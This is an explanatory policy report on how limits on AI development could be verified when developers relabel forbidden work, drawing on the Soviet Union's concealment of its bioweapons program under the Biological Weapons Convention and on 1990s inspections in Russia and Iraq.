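# Verifying limits on AI development when the work can be relabeled: lessons from the bioweapons treaty

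## What would an AI limit have to check, and why look at bioweapons?

Limits on AI development are rules that governments adopt, alone or by agreement, on how capable AI systems may become, how fast they may advance, or how much computing power may be used to develop them. Verifying a limit means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is complying with it. This is hard for AI because forbidden work looks very much like permitted work, with the same buildings, the same chips, and often the same staff. A state or company could therefore continue forbidden work under a different name.

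Suppose a government requires AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving less for building stronger models. The figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A company truthfully reports that one of its data centers serves customers. But one customer is a partner firm that collects large numbers of the model's answers, grades them and returns the best ones, which the company uses to train its next model. The company could instead train on its own records of customers' conversations. In either case, an auditor would correctly find that the data center serves real customers, even though its output is also being used to improve the next model.

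The forecasters raise this problem themselves. They propose that companies also promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data, and that auditors get roughly the access of a privileged employee to check this. They think interviews with whistleblowers might be enough instead if the penalties were harsh enough. Auditors would then have to follow the data, and counting chips would not help them do that.

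### Compute, and why proposals start there

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and making or using one means doing simple arithmetic on those numbers over and over. AI chips are processors that do many of these calculations at once, and a large data center holds many thousands of these chips. Compute is the usual word for computing power used for AI. Training is creating or improving a model by running it on examples and adjusting its numbers to make the results better. Inference is running a model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer.

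The total compute in a training run is a count of FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a yardstick (they convert other chips into "H100-equivalents"), can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. Say a training run gets 40 percent of that in practice. Then 10,000 such chips running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, come to

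10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A cap on the size of training runs limits totals like this one, which count operations regardless of their purpose. The same chips would also perform an enormous number of operations if they spent the 100 days answering customers, and an inspector could not tell from the count alone whether they had been training a model or serving customers. The distinction between training and inference also does not match the one between forbidden and permitted work. Capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable, includes experiments and data generation as well as training, and generating data with a model is inference.

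Most proposals still begin with compute, largely because the other ingredients of AI development are harder to monitor. Researchers can take ideas with them when they leave, and code and data are easy to copy. Data centers and their power supplies are large physical objects, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements. Once the parties have identified a site, they can require its owner to provide logs of how it used the chips. Daley expects that chips will eventually be able to prove cryptographically how their owner used them without revealing the details of the training.

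Scale also makes limits easier to check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of AI chips for several months. This covers the most advanced development and leaves out smaller projects. They also caution that even if inspectors could prove a model took fewer than X operations to train, someone would still have to show that staying under X makes anyone safer, which is true of every compute rule.

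### Three evasions and four questions

The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. It used three evasions that an AI developer could also use, and each undermines a different kind of check.

Relabeling is continuing restricted work under the name of a permitted activity. Most arms-control agreements begin with a declaration, a party's own report of its relevant sites, equipment and activities. If the party lists forbidden work as a permitted activity, an auditor who compares the declaration with the rule will find nothing wrong. Safety research would be a convenient label for restricted AI work. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty telling it from capabilities research, partly because companies know far more than regulators do and partly because most projects will mix the two.

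A cover story is a plausible permitted purpose given for a site, purchase or project. Soviet officials called it a "legend". Cover stories undermine site visits because an inspector may see the same things whether or not the story is true. In a data center, those things are racks of chips, cooling equipment and a few technicians. Cover stories work best where the equipment is dual-use, meaning it can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes, and few kinds of equipment seem more dual-use than AI chips.

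A hidden budget is money, equipment or staff for a restricted program that appears in no account the other side can see. Nuclear inspectors compare the material a state has made or bought with what it can account for, a method called material balance. A gap suggests that some of the material has gone elsewhere. Inspectors could do the same with chips, but a hidden budget could defeat the check. If a state bought 20,000 chips through an unmonitored channel, they would be missing from both figures and no gap would appear. The method works only if the purchase figure comes from someone other than the buyer, such as the manufacturer.

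Baker and colleagues, three of whom work at the research institute RAND, divide what inspectors would have to establish into four parts. Two concern uses of compute that a party has declared, and two concern undeclared uses. The table lists each part as a question, applied to the company with the customer-serving data center.

| Question | A violation at the example company |
|---|---|
| Do the reports describe declared work accurately? | The company reports inference for customers while the chips train a model |
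| Does the declared work comply with the rules? | The reports are accurate, but the model fails a test that the agreement requires |
| Do known data centers also run undeclared work? | Some of the chips in the reported building run a job that appears in no report |
| Do undeclared data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, exist? | The company has a second site that it has told nobody about |

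The opening case is hard to classify. The company has no secret site and no unreported job, and its report on the data center is accurate but incomplete. Somebody would find the violation only by examining the next model and asking where its training data came from. A regime that checked only chips would miss it. Baker and colleagues do cover this case, because their question about accurate reports includes whether a developer produced a model the way it claims, using the data it claims.

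They conclude that states could eventually answer all four questions using features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and information from whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices, and the technical methods will probably remain open to circumvention until they do. The methods that depend on people could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal those staff are.

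Daley sketches a modest agreement between the United States and China. Both would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers, and would allow no such run without monitoring. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. If they did not match, it could request managed access, an inspection under rules that let the host protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. This is weaker than a limit because each side could keep developing AI as long as it gave warning.

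Even so, Daley doubts that better instruments would solve the problem, because access that reassures one side may expose something valuable on the other. His example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

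### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, or the weapons and equipment for using them in war. The convention relies on a general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans things by intended purpose, rather than a list of forbidden organisms, so it covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. But this also means that the same laboratory may be lawful or unlawful depending on what its owners intend to do with the results. The convention has no inspectorate to check their intent, and an attempt to add inspections failed in 2001. Its members hold review conferences, share information voluntarily and consult one another about suspicions.

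People who write about AI agreements keep returning to the bioweapons treaty because it broadly bans a dual-use technology and has major powers among its members, but nobody was given the job of checking compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the lesson, compares five security arrangements: the bioweapons treaty; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals; the organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention; and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. The paper examines what powers each had and what happened when a member broke the rules.

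The clearest contrast is with the chemical weapons treaty. Its inspectors make routine visits, and a member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection of the suspected site, which can begin within 12 hours of notification and which the host has no right to refuse. The bioweapons treaty has no such inspections, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet program. Wasil and colleagues blame this on the lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting, and they conclude that any international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification as its foundation.

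That conclusion looks a little too simple given their own cases. Iran was subject to IAEA inspection when it began secret nuclear work around the turn of the century, but an exiled opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed the work in 2002. The IAEA was able to investigate afterwards. It found Iran in violation and reported it to the UN Security Council, and sanctions followed. So inspectors may be more useful for confirming a hidden program after someone reveals it than for discovering one. A country can also stop admitting inspectors, as Russia did with American inspectors in 2022 under New START, the latest of the START treaties.

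Daley draws methods from arms control but warns against applying its strategy to AI. Some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. If a large enough lead in AI turned out to be permanent, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring, and no inspection technology would change that.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

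No binding international agreement limits AI development. So far there have only been talks, most of them between the United States and China. The two presidents agreed in May that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that a first round had taken place by late September, while President Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

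After a summit that week, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. A meeting for the dialogue was due by November. China also agreed to the channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides did not make clear which incidents would count or what each would have to tell the other.

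Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account had one line about better coordination and keeping AI under human control. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, had reasonably hoped for more. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. The most specific result, described by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), was an understanding that humans must be involved in any major military action. This understanding concerns the use of AI and does not limit its development.

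Some of the pressure for limits comes from inside the industry. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a limit itself. The world currently "lacks" such tools, according to the letter as quoted in Fortune (2026).

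Pachocki has since gone further and proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Fauchet (2026) replies in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that a company that holds itself to a stricter standard falls behind its rivals. The pledge that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September gives some support to that worry. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes it as "morally binding", with audits left to the companies' own boards and no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

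The US government has used stronger powers, but over the release of models rather than their training. Fortune reported that in the summer Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its models. Neither measure stopped a company from training its next model. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence, and two colleagues have bills on AI safety and an AI "kill switch". In mid-September none of the three proposals had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

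## How did the Soviet Union hide a banned weapons program behind civilian work?

When the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons, but it had been developing them since 1928 and had recently begun a large expansion. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to belong to the civilian microbiology industry. Western governments learned Biopreparat's real purpose only in 1989, when one of its institute directors defected.

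Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked on this civilian side. Arms-control scholars Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists for their 2012 history. Russia keeps the official archives closed and has made it a crime to divulge information about the program, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their book by the Federation of American Scientists.

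### Who ran Biopreparat

According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), a top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the development of modern biotechnology for military use and the creation of Biopreparat. Glavmikrobioprom, which ran the civilian microbiology industry, formally set up Biopreparat in April 1974, two years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Some accounts give 1973 as the founding date, the year of another secret decree.

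Also in 1974, a separate edict launched a program to use biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein. Zilinskas counts that industry among the six factors behind the decision to expand the weapons program, because it could provide believable cover.

Biopreparat was officially part of this industry, but in practice it reported to the 15th Directorate, the military body that ran the biological weapons program. Yefim Smirnov, a general and former health minister, headed the directorate until 1985. The Defense Ministry also had its own biological institutes in Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. Leitenberg's 2013 slides for CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, describe another layer of control, the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw every stage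 of Soviet weapons development from building the facilities to the finished weapon.

Two civilian ministries also took part. According to Rimmington's *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2021), the agriculture ministry had housed a secret department for weapons against crops and livestock since 1958, with six institutes. The health ministry contributed part of its anti-plague system, a network of institutes and field stations that monitored plague and other dangerous diseases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has written a history of the network, found that three of its six institutes worked on both defensive and offensive tasks from the early 1970s. Military officers ran some of these institutes. The general who became director of the lead institute in the 1960s had headed the military institute in Kirov and brought some of his staff with him.

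The rest of the anti-plague system went on trapping rodents and tracing outbreaks. It had been a real public health service long before the army used it, which made it a good place to hide weapons work. As far as Zilinskas (2006) could establish in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, every other country with a biological weapons program kept it entirely within the military.

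Estimates of the program's size differ, partly because they count different things. The table compares figures from the sources above and three others: *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programs; *Biohazard* (1999), the memoir of Biopreparat's former deputy director, Ken Alibek; and a separate summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Source | People | Sites |
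|---|---|---|
| Davis | At least 50,000, plus about 15,000 in Defense Ministry facilities | 52 under Biopreparat |
| Alibek | More than 60,000 in the whole program, about 30,000 of them in Biopreparat | "Dozens", with no exact count |
| Rimmington | 30,000 to 40,000 in Biopreparat | Five main institutes, five dual-use plants and numerous design and pilot facilities |
| Federation of American Scientists | 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in Defense Ministry laboratories | 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes; other estimates say at least 47 |
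| CISSM | No total | Five main Biopreparat facilities and 40 others |

Davis and Alibek roughly agree on a total of 60,000 to 65,000 people, but disagree about how many worked outside the Defense Ministry's facilities. The Federation's total is closer to 40,000. The site counts are also less alarming than they look, because Davis's 52 sites include workshops, garages and cover operations as well as laboratories.

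### Three explanations for the same laboratory

Soviet officials gave each Biopreparat institute two nested cover stories, known as legends. Which one people heard depended on who they were and how much they had already noticed.

The open legend, meant for local residents and anyone else without a clearance, described the institute as civilian, which was partly true. According to the CISSM slides, the civilian share was 15 percent and existed for cover. Davis likewise writes that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any Biopreparat site. The Federation of American Scientists instead describes staff divided about evenly between new weapons and "cures and antidotes". These accounts may differ because they don't all count medical work for the military as civilian. In any case, the institutes had real civilian work to show visitors.

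The closed legend was for people who had noticed something that civilian work could not explain. A provincial official who became curious about the local institute would be told that it was doing secret research on defense against biological attack. The treaty allows defensive research, and the story also explained the guards and the secrecy. In Zilinskas's example, officials would explain work on a dangerous virus as vaccine development.

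This legend was convincing because the Soviet Union did have a secret defensive program, called Problem 5. A health ministry commission assigned its tasks to civilian institutes, which worked on detecting and treating diseases. Most of the scientists doing this work did not know it was part of a biological defense program. Institute directors sometimes spent hours translating coded orders into ordinary scientific language, then had to put the results back into code.

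Weapons scientists at Biopreparat knew about Problem 5 because it was their cover, but the scientists working on Problem 5 knew nothing of the weapons program, with the possible exception of some institute directors. An inspector who interviewed the Problem 5 scientists could have received honest, detailed answers that supported the cover story.

Only people with a special clearance, known as "F", officially knew the program's offensive purpose. The clearance ranked above top secret, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*. At Vector, the large virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had it.

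More people than that must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. But guessing did not mean they could prove it to a foreign government. Two KGB departments at each institute controlled its documents, records and all its communications. AI proposals that rely on whistleblowers could run into the same problem.

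Alibek's recruitment shows how the cover stories worked on a newcomer. In 1975 a man in a dark suit visited his medical institute and offered him work connected with "biological defense". Alibek writes that he assumed this was not the whole truth but was too flattered to care. At his first posting, his commander reprimanded him for arriving in uniform. A KGB officer gave him forms that described the work as defensive, then told him that a treaty banned biological weapons and that the Americans were lying about obeying it. The conversation took five minutes, and no official ever raised the ethics of the work with him again.

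Other Biopreparat scientists say they never heard about the treaty, according to the CISSM slides. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had taken effect but did not print its first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks.

### Factories waiting for a war

Biopreparat also took over factories that would make civilian products in peacetime but could switch to biological agents in wartime. Soviet planners called these mobilization plants. Two of the oldest, at Berdsk and Omutninsk, dated from the late 1950s, when the government was expanding the chemical and microbiological industries. The agriculture ministry had mobilization plants too.

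The complex at Omutninsk officially made pesticides and other farm chemicals. A plant there had in fact produced pesticides from microbes since the 1960s, and the 15th Directorate expanded it as a wartime reserve. When Alibek arrived in 1975, more than 10,000 people lived and worked at the complex. A concrete wall and an electric fence surrounded the working area, but trucks came and went all day, children played in one part of the grounds, and the guards at the gate never wore uniforms. He thought it could have passed for any of the dozens of remote, self-sufficient factory towns the Soviet Union built.

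A visitor would have learned little more inside. Bacteria grow the same way for a pesticide, a vaccine or a weapon, so the basic equipment is the same. New staff at Omutninsk began their training with harmless microbes. As long as a mobilization plant stayed in reserve, it could be making exactly what its managers said it made. Its military side was largely spare capacity, trained people and a plan for wartime. Davis estimates that at least nine Soviet sites could each have produced hundreds of tons of agent. A visitor with sales records might have asked why a pesticide factory needed so much equipment, but the treaty gave no foreigner the right to visit or see the records.

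Sometimes civilian and military work differed only in who placed the order. The anti-plague institutes, for example, made plague vaccine for both purposes. Vaccine ordered directly by the health ministry went to people living near natural sources of the disease, while vaccine ordered through the ministry's secret Second Directorate was for wartime defense. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that the institute in Irkutsk produced and stored 10 million doses a year for use in a war. This defensive work was legal, but nobody could have told the two kinds of order apart by looking at the vaccine.

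Soviet leaders knew that weapon stockpiles and the lines for filling munitions would be much harder to explain away than other evidence. By November 1986 they expected that a future chemical weapons treaty would bring foreign inspectors into the country. According to the CISSM slides, which draw on the papers of a Central Committee official, Vitaly Kataev, the Politburo responded by setting a timetable to destroy both. The Defense Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, into 1990, and advanced research continued throughout. The prospect of inspections therefore put pressure mainly on the parts of the program that had no civilian explanation.

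The program's scientists also planned for inspections. Davis writes that its leaders expected arms control to intrude further on sovereign states and wanted production equipment small and mobile enough to escape both inspectors and bombs.

### How the money moved

The Soviet leadership kept the program's budget from the civilian planners who managed the rest of the economy. Alibek describes a special department inside Gosplan, the state planning committee, where a high-ranking general administered the money for operations and construction.

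The civilian anti-plague institutes received their public health funds directly from the health ministry. Their weapons money came from Glavmikrobioprom and Biopreparat but passed through the same ministry, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found. An outsider who saw only the last transfer would have seen a health ministry paying a health institute.

The extra money left traces. Institutes with weapons tasks had larger staffs, newer equipment and plenty of supplies, while those that worked mostly on public health were worse off. An analyst who compared similar institutes might have wondered why. Biopreparat also bought equipment in the West, so foreign suppliers had records of its purchases. But those records would have shown a pharmaceutical institute buying laboratory equipment, which would have raised little suspicion.

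The program's total cost is uncertain. Davis estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion rubles in its first 15 years, an average of 100 million a year. Alibek writes that in 1990 he had authority to spend the equivalent of $200 million, including $70 million for new buildings, and that the whole program spent close to $1 billion that year. Even at the official exchange rate, which valued a ruble at more than a dollar, Davis's average is less than a fifth of Alibek's total. Part of the gap exists because Davis's figure is a minimum and covers only Biopreparat.

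Sources also disagree about funding. Alibek says money was never a problem, even in 1990, but Zilinskas writes that Biopreparat's institutes had to cut back after Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 to shrink the program. Without Soviet accounts, it is hard to say who is right. Outsiders also do not know how much the Defense Ministry spent from its separate budget, or how the general at Gosplan disguised the program in the state's books.

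### Why did Soviet leaders cheat?

One explanation is that scientists wanted money for genetics. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded the state to suppress the subject under Stalin and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, and Soviet biology was far behind by the time he lost official support in 1964. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, decided that only the military would pay for it to catch up. He reportedly said that the party leadership would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine. But nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov's influence was decisive, and several said he had little personal interest in weapons.

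If this is right, relabeling went in both directions. Scientists presented basic genetics as weapons research to get money from the generals, who then presented weapons research as civilian biotechnology to deceive everyone else.

The generals agreed even though the older program had been so unproductive in the 1960s that, according to Domaradskij, the military command considered closing it. Smirnov believed strongly in biological weapons, and Brezhnev left most military decisions to the Defense Ministry. The General Staff thought the United States was ahead in strategic arms and worried about China after the border fighting of 1969. Zilinskas adds that the program was very likely to stay secret. The treaty had no inspectors, which must have made that judgment easier.

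Many Soviet officials may also have believed that the Americans were cheating, even though President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969 and reporters had watched the weapons being destroyed. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited the former weapons buildings, which were being turned into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The story in Moscow was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. The Soviet Union was about to do nearly the same thing itself. Senior intelligence officials probably knew the story was false, but Zilinskas notes that military intelligence regularly exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get funding for their projects.

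The United States may have encouraged this belief. In the 1960s the FBI and the army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons, partly through double agents. After Nixon's announcement, they added the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. They stopped in mid-1971, when an official who understood the danger alerted the National Security Council. The Soviet leadership decided to expand its own program between 1969 and 1971, around the time the United States was spreading this claim.

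Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" but have found no evidence that it influenced the decision. According to the CISSM slides, neither the available Politburo documents nor any account of the scientists' 1971 memorandum to the party leadership mentions it, and no informant had ever heard of it. This is some evidence against an important effect, but it is not conclusive because the files of the 15th Directorate and military intelligence, where such reports would most likely be, are still closed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the two historians consider it possible that the deception strengthened an existing belief.

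None of these motives shows what the weapons were for. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whether the intended target was the United States, China or Europe.

### What the West knew before and after the defections

Western intelligence agencies seem to have known little about the program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describe the declassified American intelligence as "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s and only somewhat better for the 1980s. An unknown number of reports are still secret and were unavailable to them, so the agencies may have known more.

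Davis blames the governments themselves. After 1972 they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let specialists move on or retire, because they believed that only nuclear weapons really mattered. In 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous", even though an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk that year had given strong grounds for suspicion. The United States protested repeatedly about the outbreak, but the main program went largely unnoticed. Meanwhile, Washington also accused the Soviet Union of making fungal toxins for use as weapons, which was false according to the CISSM slides.

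Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, went to the British embassy in Paris during a trip to France in 1989 and asked for asylum. Most accounts date this to October, though Zilinskas gives March. Pasechnik could tell the British that the civilian network existed largely to develop weapons, which they could not learn from satellites or published research. He could also describe the network's size and chain of command.

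The United States and Britain confronted Moscow privately in May 1990. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission wrote the reply, and Alibek, then a Biopreparat official, took it to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov. Karpov told Alibek he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Many of Karpov's colleagues knew less than he did. The CISSM slides list only four people at the top who knew everything: Gorbachev, the defense minister, the head of the KGB, and Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defense industry. Even Zaikov's memorandum to Gorbachev about the program that month contained some false information. A diplomat who signed a false declaration might therefore have believed it.

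Pasechnik's evidence led to the first foreign visits to Biopreparat sites in 1991. Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992, several months after President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the program existed. He confirmed Pasechnik's account and, as a manager who had run one of Biopreparat's largest plants, added knowledge of how the whole organization worked, including production. According to Davis, his information helped convince the United States and Britain that offensive work was continuing, and they openly challenged the Russian government about it as late as 1993.

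Historians dispute some of what Alibek says about the weapons. He described work on arming the SS-18, an intercontinental missile, as a new project in 1988. Leitenberg replies in the CISSM slides that the work began in the 1970s and stalled, that nobody ever completed the system, and that Alibek did not mention it when American officials first questioned him. Davis, however, writes that missiles carrying plague were available before 1985.

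Alibek believes that Soviet troops used the disease tularemia against the German army near Stalingrad in 1942, based on the pattern of the outbreak and a conversation with an elderly officer. Leitenberg calls the allegation spurious. Alibek is more reliable on Biopreparat, where he worked for 17 years and where other former staff support much of his account. Neither he nor Pasechnik had worked inside the Defense Ministry's institutes, and no one from the ministry has spoken truthfully about them in public.

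## What did inspectors learn in Russia and Iraq?

In the 1990s, foreign inspectors in Russia and Iraq dealt with governments that had prepared cover stories. American and British teams visited seven civilian sites in Russia and saw enough to confirm what defectors had told them. But they never entered a military laboratory, and Russia never gave a full account of its bioweapons program. In Iraq, UN inspectors used purchase records to build a strong case that the government was hiding a biological weapons program, which it then admitted. Before the 2003 war, however, foreign governments took gaps in the same kind of records as proof that Iraq still had weapons, when it did not.

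### The first visits to Biopreparat

The United States and Britain kept their protest of 15 May 1990 private, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. American officials gave the Soviets several versions of a CIA summary of Pasechnik's evidence. According to CISSM, Gorbachev first promised to find out about the program, then denied having one and said he had heard that the Americans had one. The written reply was also false. But that year he invited the two governments to visit Biopreparat sites together.

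The two sides then had to negotiate the length of each visit, the boundaries of each site, and which vaccinations the visitors needed. They also agreed in advance which sites the team would see. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), David Kelly, a British inspector who worked in both Russia and Iraq, writes that the long talks gave Soviet officials time to clean up and to prepare a cover story for each institute. The Soviets were also destroying the weapon stockpiles and filling lines, as the Politburo had ordered.

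In January 1991 a team of no more than 15 people, including interpreters, visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts closed the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, saying quarantine rules required it. At Koltsovo, the home of Vector, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts described test chambers as agricultural equipment and said a set of enclosed mills was for grinding salt.

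The team could not work with documents, and the hosts disputed its right to take samples. It could see the equipment, which was harder to remove than paper, and the hosts explained it poorly. The team found no "smoking gun", in Kelly's words, but what it saw matched Pasechnik's account. Alibek, who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, later confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the team.

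In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites in return. It found run-down bunkers, production vessels and abandoned filling lines left from the program Nixon ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States had kept its weapons capability in reserve. Kelly considers this an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. The claim was also easy to make, because inspectors cannot tell from old equipment whether its owner intends to use it again.

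### Why the trilateral process collapsed

Under American pressure, Yeltsin publicly admitted early in 1992 that the program had existed, and in April he issued a decree to end it. But many of the military officials who had run it gained control of the commission overseeing its closure, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. That summer another defector from the Leningrad institute gave the West new evidence of violations. The United States and Britain protested again, and in September the three governments issued a joint statement.

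Russia agreed to let the other two governments visit any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors protected commercial secrets. The statement also provided for working groups on scientific exchanges, the conversion of weapons facilities and other matters, but the three governments carried out only the visits to non-military sites. According to CISSM, the statement also promised access to military sites. The procedures for those visits soon became the main dispute.

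The process began in November 1992 with a Russian inquiry, ordered by Yeltsin, into the Leningrad institute. Russian academics conducted it. American and British officials attended as observers, but in practice they asked the questions while the academics watched. After four days the Russians concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper.

American and British teams made four more visits in October 1993 and January 1994, to Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and, for the second time, Obolensk. They were supposed to give only 24 hours' notice, though travel problems sometimes extended this to a weekend. Despite the short notice, the hosts were clearly prepared.

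A more serious problem was deciding what counted as a site. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations that the visitors wanted to see. The hosts insisted on a legal definition, under which a neighboring building could be off limits because it belonged to a different organization. The visitors could see such a building only if they gave up one of their four sites.

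Even so, the visitors saw features at three of the plants that the stated work could not easily explain: hardened buildings for large-scale production, space for filling weapons, and much stronger containment than current work required. Kelly treats this as evidence of Soviet violations after 1975. The evidence was less useful for judging what Russia was doing in 1994, and Western analysts still disagreed about whether the program was active, dormant or beyond revival.

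The visits also had to be reciprocal, which Britain had opposed from the start. Russia had more sites of legitimate concern than Britain or the United States, so equal numbers of visits would have left many Russian sites unseen. Reciprocity also let Russia present the problem as mutual. Russian inspectors went to two American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene.

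Russian inspectors in Britain suspected Evans Medical, a Liverpool company, of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War. Government advisers helped it respond to requests for access, and Kelly writes that it comfortably showed it had never done prohibited work. So managed access could work when the host had nothing to hide and wanted to prove it. Kelly thinks the method failed in Russia because it needs a high level of cooperation, and a host that misuses it creates more suspicion.

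In 1994 the talks turned to "Rules of the Road" for future visits. The rules would have limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives. Russian negotiators insisted on settling them, along with lists of definitions, before anyone could visit a military site. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. The United States and Britain gave confidential accounts of their former programs in April. Russia gave its account in October, and it fell far short of what they had expected.

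By then the three governments had little will to continue. The United States and Britain had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. The last recorded step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans never answered. The military institutes remained closed to inspectors. Zilinskas reports that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

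### The animal-feed plant at Al Hakam

Iraq had far less control over its inspections than Russia did. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect them and supervise their destruction. Iraq claimed that its biological program had consisted of ten people doing basic defensive research.

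Iraq had built a weapons factory at Al Hakam, which began producing biological agents in 1989. After the Gulf War, Iraq converted the factory to civilian use to hide its purpose, according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a report by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. Iraq claimed that Al Hakam had always been intended to make single-cell protein, an animal feed produced by growing microbes.

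Inspectors who visited Al Hakam disagreed about whether the plant could be used to produce biological weapons. An internal UNSCOM report from 1994 concluded that it could not, according to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons. The report is said to have infuriated some members of the inspection team and UNSCOM's own analysts.

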